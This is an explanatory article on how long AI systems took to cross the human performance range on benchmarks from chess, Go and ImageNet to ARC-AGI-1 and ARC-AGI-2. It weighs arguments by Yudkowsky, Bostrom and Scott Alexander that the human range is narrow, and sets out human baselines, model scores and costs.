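# Benchmarks on which AI models were slow to reach or pass human performance

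## The claim that the human range is narrow

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems with one another, and often with people who take the same test. The human range on a task runs from an ordinary adult's score to the best individual's. Early AI systems tend to score below this range. Later ones score within it, and on some tasks the best have scored above it.

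Some forecasters hold that the range of human performance is narrow. If they are right, then on almost any task, an AI system that matches an ordinary person should soon surpass the best expert. Several benchmarks seem to provide evidence against this view, because AI models were slow to reach or pass human scores on tests of abstract puzzles, research engineering, specialist knowledge and everyday computer use. The dispute over how wide the range is began before any of these tests existed, and it drew on board games and image recognition.

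A crossing is the best AI score's rise from the bottom of the human range to above its top. Time below is how long the best AI score stayed under the range, and time inside is how long it stayed within it. Either can be long while the other is short, and the claim that the human range is narrow concerns only the time inside.

### A long scale of minds

The best-known picture of a narrow human range comes from *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. It first appeared on 23 May 2008, according to the LessWrong post *Seq Rerun My Childhood Role Model*. Yudkowsky draws two scales of intelligence. The first, the scale of everyday life, runs from the "village idiot" at the left end to Einstein at the right. The second puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left, with the last two side by side,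 and continues far to the right. He argues that people mistake the first scale for the whole one because they deal socially only with other people.

Yudkowsky places Einstein and the village idiot close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had some minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky likens to engine tweaks, but he argues that the two men's brains differ far less in design from each other than either does from a chimpanzee's.

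Yudkowsky recalls that when he showed the diagram to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter at a conference in 2006, Hofstadter disagreed and said Einstein should be far to the right.

On the long line, the human range looks small compared with both the stretch below it and the stretch above it. Yudkowsky's examples for the stretch above are mostly from science fiction, such as a computer the size of Jupiter, and he concedes that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy. His better argument is that the brain evolved for hunting and for quarrels over meat, and needs its full power to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper, so there is probably a good deal of room for improvement. But room above the human range does not affect how long AI takes to get through it, since a program could take fifty years to go from beginner to champion and still have plenty of room to improve.

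The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, writes that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in thinking the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds people in virtually all areas. A stronger version, quoted on Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* page, is that from a less parochial perspective a dumb person and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds".

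In the book this bears on takeoff, the rise of AI from about human level to superintelligence. Bostrom treats the growth of a system's intelligence as a fraction:

rate of growth = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. If clever and dull people share nearly the same design, one might expect recalcitrance to be low between their levels of intelligence. Bostrom adds that effort could jump at a "crossover point" where the system starts doing most of the work of improving itself. He wants readers to take a fast or moderate takeoff seriously, though he does not rule out a slow one.

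Brundage also cites several doubters. The economist Robin Hanson thinks intelligence is just a name for having many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it. If he is right, there is little reason to expect the human range to be narrow in every domain. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for a strong link between a technology's funding and its rate of progress and found surprisingly little evidence of one.

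### Three versions of the claim

The picture supports at least three different claims, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing.

- (a) AI crosses the human range quickly on every task.
- (b) The human range is narrow on a scale of general ability.
- (c) Crossing the human range takes little engineering effort.

Yudkowsky's diagram depicts (b). His remarks about shared brain parts fit (c) better, since they concern how different two designs are rather than how much each can do. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, the fullest reply to him, similarly distinguishes performance from development effort, meaning how hard it is to build a machine that performs at a given level.

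Either of versions (b) and (c) can be true without the other. A small change in design might produce an enormous change in what a mind can do, which would make the range wide but easy to cross. The range might also be narrow but hard to cross, if the last few points of performance take decades of work.

Version (a) is a forecast that people usually derive from the other two. Scott Alexander spelled it out in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, he wrote, then for all anyone knows it could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

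Benchmarks test (a) directly, and because (a) covers every task, one slow crossing is enough to refute it. Its defenders can fall back on the view, described by AI Impacts, that board games are the exception and that AI will quickly cross the gap between mediocre and excellent people on most problems, which a handful of slow cases cannot refute.

### How long past crossings took

AI Impacts (October 2020) published a series of case studies on this question. The table gives their estimates, with "time below" measured from the first known attempt at the task.

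| Task | AI enters the human range | AI reaches the top | Time below | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 0 years | about 49 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | under 19 years | over 30 years |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 4 years | about 38 years, at least 33 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018, high professional level only | about 0 years | about 20 years |
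| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | over 14 years | 3 years |

The chess figure rests on Elo ratings, which are calculated from players' results against each other. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about three quarters of the score. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) places a beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating on record at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. A 1957 program seems to have played at about 800, though that number comes from a graph whose sources nobody has traced. There is firmer evidence that programs had passed the best human by 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and the highest-rated human 2851. IBM's Deep Blue more famously beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not show that the machine had the higher rating.

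The early evidence for Go is thinner. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the 1980s, because Go programs of the time did not play in human tournaments and so had no ratings. It dates the end of the crossing to 2017. In May of that year, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and by October a newer version was winning 89 games in 100 against the one that had beaten him.

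The end date is less clear for draughts. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) uses 1994, when the program Chinook won a match against Marion Tinsley, the best player in the game's history. But all six games they played were draws, and Chinook won the title because Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Chinook in 1994 could fairly be described as close to as good as the best player, and AI Impacts itself calls the data somewhat unreliable.

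AI may not have fully crossed the human range in StarCraft, a strategy video game, by 2018. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) counts from 1998, when programmers could apparently already write a bot that beat a novice, to 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional known as MaNa 5–0. MaNa seems to have ranked 13th in that year's championship circuit. The match also used StarCraft II, a later game than the one used for the 1998 starting point, and the comparison with people depends on how fast the program is allowed to issue commands. Twenty years is therefore best read as a minimum for the time AI spent within the human range.

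ImageNet is the only one of these benchmarks on which AI crossed the human range quickly. It is a large collection of photographs sorted into noun categories, and a system gets five guesses at the category of each one. For the bottom of the range, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) used the results of five untrained people, staff and friends, whose error rates ran from 11% to 26% with a median of 19%. For the top, it used the better of two annotators who had practised on the categories, with an error rate of 5.1%. The neural network AlexNet passed the untrained median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and a Microsoft network passed the practised annotator in 2015 with 4.5%.

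Those baselines affect how much the three years can show. The top of the human range in chess is the best of a very large number of people who have devoted their lives to the game, whereas in ImageNet it is one annotator on a task that nobody does for fun. AI Impacts says it does not know how well a highly talented person could do with training. Such a person might have stayed ahead of AI for some years more. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took up a prompt from AI Impacts, treats the same 5.1% error as *average* human performance and calls a system superhuman only at half that error. By that standard, AI finished crossing the human range in 2017.

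The same project also covers a case outside board games and vision, the poker game limit Texas hold 'em. A program played better than average in 1997, and an unbeatable one arrived 18 years later, in 2015. Those 18 years cover only the upper part of the human range. A program from 1983 or 1984 already seems to have played at a level between a first-time player and the top professionals, which would mean that programs took around thirty years to cross the range. The project could not make a better estimate because researchers had tested poker programs almost exclusively against professionals, and nobody had recorded how beginners would fare.

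AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* examines software that detects this eye disease in images of the back of the eye. The systems started just below expert level and took around ten years to reach it. Such slow progress across what looks like a small part of the human range is hard to reconcile with (a), even if board games are treated as the exception.

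### What differences between people can show

This record is evidence against version (a). Versions (b) and (c) are harder to judge, and AI Impacts approaches them by asking how much people differ. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Both groups were already selected for ability, so the whole human range should be wider still. AI Impacts concludes that the range is large compared with the space below it, but leaves open how far the space above extends.

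Part of that variation surely comes from training rather than the brain. Nearly everyone who scores zero on the Putnam could score higher after some years of practice, and a gap that practice can close is poor evidence about general ability. AI Impacts acknowledges this, and also that its best-documented cases are board games. It says general intelligence may behave differently, for example because training affects it less, which leaves (b) open.

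On (c), AI Impacts makes an argument based on harmful mutations. Each generation carries new ones, and natural selection removes them only gradually. Some presumably affect the brain, so people differ in ability according to how many they carry. The amount of variation depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection for intelligence, and the harm that an average mutation does, but not on how hard it is to design a better brain. Similarly, a machine that is easy to damage by breaking a random part can still be hard to design, or to improve by adding a random part.

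This explains how brains with the same parts can perform very differently, just as the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as quickly as mediocre runners with the same limbs. It therefore greatly weakens the anatomical argument for a narrow range. But it also means that large differences between people are not evidence that an engineer must work hard to get from one level to the next. AI Impacts accepts that, without knowing where human variation comes from, one can conclude very little from it about the pace of AI.

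The historical record bears on (c) more directly than biology does, because many people were trying to build better programs throughout those decades. But AI Impacts cautions that the old crossing times are a weaker guide if future progress happens very differently, for instance through AI systems that improve themselves.

### Alexander's attempt to reconcile the two sides

Alexander once believed the narrow-range argument and used Go to support it. In 1997 the best Go program needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Grace's longer series changed his mind because it showed decades of gradual improvement before the leap. He was puzzled that the data went against the argument from brains, which still seemed to him like common sense.

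He did not think harmful mutations were enough to solve it. They explain why people vary, but the step from a mouse to an average person still looks immeasurably larger than the step from an average person to Einstein.

Alexander considers whether the human range is wide in chess because the brain did not evolve to play it, but he thinks driving is a counterexample. He imagines a child who can run only Minecraft on a powerful gaming computer, so she has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The calculator is very slow, however fast the computer is. Most people may play chess in a similarly indirect way, while masters use more of the brain's real power. The range would then be narrow in tasks the brain evolved for. But driving relies on seeing objects and coordinating movement, which brains do natively, and when he wrote, self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst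 human drivers and the best.

Alexander also considers the possibility that a task combines several sub-abilities. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any person but copes worse with ice or an animal on the road, and its average falls within the range of human drivers. He thinks this explanation is true but incomplete. He finds it odd that the average of abilities far above and far below human level should fall inside the human range so often.

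His preferred explanation abandons the long scale of minds. Maybe people are so far beyond other animals that even the variation among people is huge. He invents a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that takes five years to reach the chimpanzee gains 4 points a year. At that speed it enters the human range after 12.5 years and leaves it after 50, so it spends 37.5 years inside the range, three times as long as it spent below it, even though the village idiot is still far cleverer than any chimpanzee.

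The numbers are made up, and the nearest real measure does not settle whether they are the right sort of numbers. The encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human as a ratio (five times against three) but smaller as a difference (2 units against 5). Whether the human range counts as narrow in sense (b) can thus depend on whether one uses ratios or differences, and the data do not determine which to use.

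If Alexander is right, (b) is false and (c) may still be true. Steady progress would take a long time to cross the human range in things like common sense or scientific planning, as it did in chess. But evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to a human in a short time, which suggests that general intelligence is easy to scale up once it exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He admits that AI progress up to then had not looked like that, and that the whole idea might be wrong.

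### Width divided by speed

The invented example rests on a relation that holds for any crossing:

time inside = width of the human range ÷ average speed of progress

In chess, both terms can be measured in real units. AI Impacts reports that programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800 Elo. That is about 37 points a year. The longer series gives a similar rate, with programs taking 49 years to cover the 2,082 points between the beginner and Carlsen's record, or about 42 points a year.

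The game itself does not determine how fast chess programs improve. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* follows programs on home computers from 1984, when the best had a rating of 1631, to 2005, when one surpassed human level. If human level means Kasparov's 2851, the best programs gained about 58 points a year, well above the average since 1957. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions of the program Stockfish and attributes 30 to 50% of the progress in computer chess to more computing power and the rest to better algorithms. Progress in both depends on how much money and talent people put in. If chess programs had gained 375 points a year, they would have covered the same 1,500 points in four years, and chess would now be a standard example of a narrow human range.

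A slow crossing may mean a wide range or slow progress, and a fast one may mean a narrow range or fast progress. The time alone isn't enough to determine which, so the record refutes (a), a claim about time, much more clearly than (b), a claim about width.

Comparing the time AI spent inside the human range with the time it spent below it can partly separate the width of the range from the speed of progress. If the speed is constant, the ratio of those times equals the ratio of the human range to the stretch below it. For ImageNet that would be 3 years to at least 14, which would make the range narrow. For chess, where the first complete program already played like a beginner, the range would take up nearly the whole scale. But the speed was not constant in image recognition. The winning error rate in the yearly ImageNet contest was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011, and then AlexNet cut it to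 about 15% in a single step. Progress sped up just as the best system entered the human range, which would shorten the time inside the range whatever its width.

The width of the human range also can't be compared across tasks. An untrained person and a trained annotator differ by about 14 percentage points on ImageNet, and a novice and a champion differ by about 2,000 Elo points in chess, but there is no way to convert one unit into the other. Whether people and models fit on one common scale is a question for separate evidence.

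### One person's score and a group's

The width of the human range also depends on whether its top is an individual or a collective score. An individual score is what one person gets on the test, while a collective score is the share of tasks solved by at least one member of a group, or by some other minimum number of members. The two can differ greatly. Suppose five people attempt ten puzzles, each person solves six, and each puzzle is solved by three people. Every individual score is 60%, but the collective score is 100%, even if a puzzle counts only when at least two people solve it.

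An AI system that solves eight of the ten has outscored every person in the room but is still 20 points short of "human performance", if that phrase means the collective score. The human range is defined as ending at the best individual, so the system has already crossed it. Treating the collective score as the top makes the range wider and the crossing date later, perhaps by years. The problem hardly arises in chess and Go, where champions play alone, but it does arise wherever test-makers pool their human results. Studies of diabetic retinopathy, for instance, usually grade each expert against the combined judgement of several, and a single expert can fall short of that standard too.

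## Years near zero and then a fast crossing on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of 1,000 visual puzzles. Most people can solve most of them, but for about five years general-purpose language models solved almost none. Some of the human scores cited for it are for individuals and others are for groups, so the top of the human range is easy to misread.

The Google researcher François Chollet introduced the puzzles as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

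One of Chollet's examples depends on counting shapes. In a simplified version, the first input has three blue crosses and one red L, and its output is a small grid with one blue cross. The second input has two blue crosses and four green Ts, and its output is one green T. The rule "copy the most common shape" fits both pairs, whereas "copy the blue shape" fits only the first. If the test input has five yellow Ls and two red crosses, the solver must draw one yellow L on a grid of the right size, and gets no credit if any cell is wrong.

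Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience, and he wanted to measure that rather than the skills a system already has. Developers can bring a program to almost any level of skill at chess with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a strong chess program need not be good at learning anything else. A strong human player, by contrast, must have learned the game through a general ability to learn.

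Chollet designed the puzzles to fit that definition. Each puzzle has its own rule, and he kept some puzzles secret so that developers could not prepare for them. Solvers need only what he calls Core Knowledge, such as the idea that objects hold together, counting to about ten, and simple geometry, and do not need language or schooling.

The 1,000 puzzles are split into four sets. The 400 training puzzles and the 400 harder evaluation puzzles are public. Another 100 are private, and the organisers use them to score competition entries that run without internet access. The last 100 are "semi-private". ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that now runs the test, says in its overview *ARC-AGI-1* that these date from mid-2024 and are used to test commercial models, whose owners could in principle see the questions.

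### What people score

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), from New York University, is the largest study of people on these puzzles. The researchers recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs, and covered all 800 public puzzles. Most participants received five puzzles, and ten to twelve people on average tried each one. Participants had three attempts and no time limit for each puzzle, and after each attempt they learned only whether it was right.

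On average, people solved 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the evaluation puzzles. The evaluation average is 60.2% if people get only two attempts, as AI systems now do. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the test, wrongly cites the same study for the claim that an average worker solves 77% of the public evaluation puzzles. The study's nearest figures, the 76.2% average and the 77.2% upper end of its estimate, are both for the training set.

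The average is somewhat uncertain because about a quarter of the participants on the evaluation set dropped out before finishing. The three-attempt average would be 55.9% if they had failed every puzzle they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. Individual results also varied widely, with a third of participants solving every evaluation puzzle they tried and a sixth solving none. LeGris and colleagues describe the average as typical of paid internet workers at that rate of pay, and they expect that different incentives would change it.

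ARC Prize's leaderboard has shown a much higher human score, 98%, under the labels "Human Panel" and "Stem Grad". *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on LessWrong, traces the score to one person, rather than a panel, who attempted all 100 private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people took that set and scored 97% and 98%. It does not identify them, but they were probably not typical adults. "Stem Grad" probably refers to one of them.

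| Human score | Who achieved it | Puzzles | Kind of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.2% | Crowd workers, two attempts | Public evaluation | Average of individuals |
| 64.2% | Crowd workers, three attempts | Public evaluation | Average of individuals |
| 76.2% | Crowd workers, three attempts | Public training | Average of individuals |
| 97% and 98% | Two testers | Private evaluation | Individual |
| 98.8% | At least one of about ten crowd workers | Public evaluation | Collective |
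| 100% | At least one of the two testers | Private evaluation | Collective |
| 100% | At least one of three people with high IQs | All puzzles in the 2019 release | Collective |

The collective scores are good evidence that the puzzles are solvable, since if ten random people from the internet try one, at least one will almost always solve it. But no individual is known to have scored 100%, and the average worker scores nearly 40 points lower. The human range on ARC-AGI-1 therefore runs from roughly 60% to 98%.

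Even that range combines scores on two sets of puzzles. Chollet and colleagues warn that the evaluation sets may not be equally hard for people, so some of the 38 points could reflect differences in puzzle difficulty rather than differences between the people solving them.

### Language models and specialised programs

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, scored 0% when researchers simply gave it the puzzles as text. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) lists GPT-4 at 2% in 2023, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. People usually mean these scores when they say AI stayed near zero for years.

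Programs written specially for the puzzles did much better from the start. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, scored 20% by brute force, trying combinations of simple grid operations until some turned the example inputs into their outputs. Three years later the best score was still only 33%. But the 2020 entries together had solved 49% of the private puzzles, counting every puzzle that at least one entry solved. Chollet and colleagues concluded that a large fraction of the puzzles are too easy to solve by brute force.

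Two newer techniques raised scores in 2024. In one, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example pairs, and kept the ones that gave the right outputs. This scored 43% on the semi-private set, compared with 5% when GPT-4o was asked for the answer directly.

The other technique is test-time training. Before answering a puzzle, the system briefly retrains a language model on that puzzle's examples and on altered copies of them, so each puzzle gets a slightly different model. The team MindsAI pioneered this in 2023. The team scored 55.5% in the 2024 competition, the highest of 1,430 teams, but won no prize because it did not publish its code.

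Meanwhile, OpenAI was training models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the first of these, o1-preview, scored 18% on the semi-private set. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly lower, at 14%, and took less than a tenth of the time. The full o1 followed in December, and ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports that it scored between 20.5% and 35%, depending on how long it reasoned. A few weeks before the crossing began, the best general-purpose models still scored well below the specialised programs, which were just short of the average person.

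### The o3-preview result and later scores

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced results for an unreleased OpenAI model now known as o3-preview. It scored 75.7% on the semi-private set with 6 attempts at reasoning through each puzzle before submitting, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computing power. On the public evaluation set, it scored 82.8% and 91.5% respectively, far above the 60.2% that the average worker scored when LeGris and colleagues gave the set to people.

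| Date | System | Score | Puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | Public evaluation | |
| 2020 | Best competition program | 20% | Private | |
| 2023 | Best competition program | 33% | Private | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | Semi-private | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o with program search | 43% | Semi-private | |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% | Semi-private | |
| November 2024 | Best competition program | 55.5% | Private | |
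| December 2024 | o1, longest reasoning | 35% | Semi-private | $1.31 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, less computing | 75.7% | Semi-private | about $26 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, more computing | 87.5% | Semi-private | about $4,560 |
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium setting | 53% | Semi-private | |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | Leaderboard | $1.88 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96% | Leaderboard | $7.17 |
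| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | Leaderboard | |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the o3-preview runs cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimates the cost from the prices of other OpenAI models, and ARC Prize has revised the figures more than once. In January 2025 the estimates were $20 per puzzle in the weaker setting and $3,400 in the stronger one, and they are now about $26 and $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, so by any of these estimates the model cost more than a person, and in the stronger setting it cost hundreds of times more.

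OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set. This was within the rules, since Chollet provided that set partly to familiarise systems with Core Knowledge, and it contained none of the puzzles that counted towards the score. But ARC Prize reports no such training for GPT-3 or GPT-4o, and it had not tested a version of o3-preview without it, so it is unclear how much of the jump came from practice on this kind of puzzle.

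The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 did considerably worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives it 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. On high, it answered only 37 of 100 puzzles before failing or timing out. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize does not count the result because easier puzzles tend to come back first. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, with less computing power for each answer and no direct training on the puzzles. Any of these changes could have lowered the score.

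Other models later passed o3-preview's score for much less money. By February 2026, according to Vahdati and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% at $1.88 per puzzle, about 2,400 times cheaper than the estimated cost of o3-preview's best run and less than the $5 that ARC Prize paid people. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored above 96%. AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI-1 Verified* (2026), a site that collects published results, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first in October 2026 with 98.5%.

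### Time below and time inside

The best AI score stayed below the human range for about five years, from the release of the puzzles in November 2019 to December 2024. AI arguably entered the range a few weeks earlier, when a system by Ekin Akyürek and others, which used test-time training, scored 62.8% on the public evaluation set, slightly above the average worker with two attempts. But it scored only 47.5% on the semi-private set, and ARC Prize regards a gap of more than ten points between the two sets as a sign that a system has been fitted too closely to the public puzzles. Using the earlier date would shorten the period below the human range by only a few weeks.

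The more important question is whether to count o3-preview, which the public never had access to. In April 2025, the released o3 was still below the average worker on both settings that ARC Prize could score. If only models that people could use count, AI entered the human range between April 2025 and February 2026.

AI passed through the human range quickly on either count. If o3-preview marks the start and GPT-6 Astra the end, it took a little under two years. The end date is less certain than the start date, because the human record of 98% and Astra's 98.5% come from different puzzles and differ by only half a puzzle on a set of 100. It is safer to say that AI has matched the best known individual but still falls short of the collective human score of 100%.

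This makes ARC-AGI-1 weak evidence against a narrow human range. AI was slow to reach the range, but version (a), the claim that AI crosses it quickly on every task, concerns only the time spent inside. The history looks much like ImageNet's, where AI also spent a long time below the range and then entered it suddenly.

The fast crossing on ARC-AGI-1 is not strong evidence for a narrow human range either, because progress sped up just as AI entered the range, as it had on ImageNet. OpenAI's language models gained 5 points in the four years to GPT-4o and then about 70 within a year. AI spent most of its time in the range gaining the last ten points or so. Each of those points removes a larger share of the remaining errors, so a log-odds scale suits such scores better than percentages.

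Scores on the test are also capped at 100%, whereas Elo ratings in chess have no upper limit. Chollet chose puzzles that people could solve without practice, so two people of very different ability could both get 97%. Harder puzzles of the same kind might spread human scores much further apart, and AI might then need longer to pass the best people.

### New methods or more computing

Chollet thinks the jump came from new methods rather than scale. On his account, an ordinary language model stores a vast number of small programs learned from human text, and it solves a problem by retrieving a program that fits and running it. This works well on familiar problems, but an ARC puzzle has a new rule, so the solver must combine known pieces into a new program. Larger models stored more programs but did not gain the ability to combine them, which would explain why scores hardly moved between GPT-3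 and GPT-4o.

Chollet believes o3-preview gained that ability by searching. It seems to have generated many chains of reasoning for each puzzle, with some kind of evaluator guiding it towards the good ones. Each chain acts as a new program written in ordinary language. Chollet says this is speculation, since OpenAI had not explained how the model works. He does not think the result amounts to general intelligence. Even with the most computing power, o3-preview failed about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, which he describes as straightforward for people.

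The competition results support him on the size of models. Vahdati and colleagues report that the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, scored 45%, and that CompressARC, with 76,000, scored between 20% and 34%. Both train on individual puzzles while solving them, and both are far smaller than any commercial language model. Greenblatt's result is further support, since he raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43% without changing the model.

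But scale can also mean computing power spent while answering, and the case for methods alone is weaker there. Greenblatt found that accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of the number of programs he sampled. Chollet and colleagues estimate that Greenblatt's approach could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. That estimate seems to conflict with Chollet's remark, in the o3-preview announcement, that throwing more compute at GPT-4 could not have produced such results. He presumably meant training a larger model of the same kind, and he has good evidence for that claim. The new methods still owed much of their success to computing power, because they let developers use it to get correct answers in a way that simply asking a language model did not.

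Vahdati and colleagues accept that the shift to computing at answer time brought the breakthrough, but doubt that the breakthrough shows better reasoning. They say they cannot tell whether larger models score higher because of reasoning, leaked test material, or optimisation for this benchmark. The Decoder points to optimisation in the title of its article, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

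There are good reasons for the suspicion. Chollet designed the puzzles to be hard to generate in large numbers, because otherwise developers could get a high score by training on them. By 2024, researchers had released 400,000 similar puzzles and a program that generates endless variants of the original training set. Competitors had also received around 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles, and each score reveals a little about the answers. This doesn't prove that the best models of 2026 got their scores by preparation, but it makes a score near 98% less informative than it would have been in 2019.

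*PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned its rule well enough to apply it to closely related puzzles. A person who understands the rule "copy the shape that appears most often" can apply it to new shapes and larger grids, but a model that found the right output in some other way may fail. Another way to separate learning from preparation is to write new puzzles, and ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025.

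## The gap reopened by ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

In May 2025, the released version of OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the crowd workers' average of 60.2%. It scored 3% on the successor, ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same coloured-grid format and also allows two attempts per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) treats any score under 5% as noise. People averaged around 60% on the new puzzles, about the same as on the old ones, although ARC Prize recruited and paid its testers differently.

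### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

ARC Prize wanted the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 to resist brute force and make capable people think. According to its *ARC-AGI-2* page, ARC Prize removed every evaluation puzzle that an entry in the 2020 competition had solved, and designed new ones after studying where AI reasoning systems failed.

Many of the old puzzles depend on a single rule, such as "objects fall down". The new ones often combine several. In one example, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, the solver stacks shapes on a side of the grid that depends on the colour of their outlines. Some puzzles also contain their own symbols. In one, coloured rectangles with holes act as a key, and the solver has to give each shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. Chollet and colleagues found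 that people took an average of 2.7 minutes on the new puzzles, whereas they could often solve the old ones almost instantly.

The human study involved 407 members of the public in San Diego. ARC Prize paid each of them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 per solved puzzle. On average, nine or ten people tried each puzzle. ARC Prize kept only the puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts, so the 100% it gives for humans is a collective score.

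### Whether the average person scores 60% or 75%

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the average human score as 60%. Vahdati and colleagues repeat that figure but add that about 75% of the people who attempted each puzzle solved it. Both figures can be right, because Chollet and colleagues calculated the 75% by averaging over puzzles rather than over attempts.

Suppose two people try an easy puzzle and both solve it, while ten try a hard one and five solve it. The puzzles' success rates are 100% and 50%, which average 75%, but only 7 of the 12 attempts (58%) succeeded.

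The human score also depends on which puzzles are counted. Of all the attempts in the study, including those on puzzles that ARC Prize later rejected, 62% succeeded. The 75% figure seems to include the public training set, where ARC Prize put the puzzles that most people found easy. Models take the semi-private set, which has no such portion. The published chart shows that an average of roughly 4.8 people solved each puzzle in that set, about half of those who tried. So 60% is a reasonable and perhaps slightly generous estimate for the bottom of the human range, and 75% is too high.

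The highest score a person could reach on ARC-AGI-2 is unknown. The study recorded 13,405 attempts in 515 sessions, or about 26 per session, so a typical participant saw far fewer than the 120 puzzles in the semi-private set.

### Scores on ARC-AGI-2

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 3.0% | |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.0% | about $0.42 |
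| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | |

AI entered the human range by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. If the average person really solves only about half of the semi-private puzzles, GPT-5.2 Pro had entered it a couple of months earlier. OpenAI's own table lists GPT-6 Astra at 95.0%. No individual's score on the full set seems to exist, so there is no way to tell whether Astra has passed the best person.

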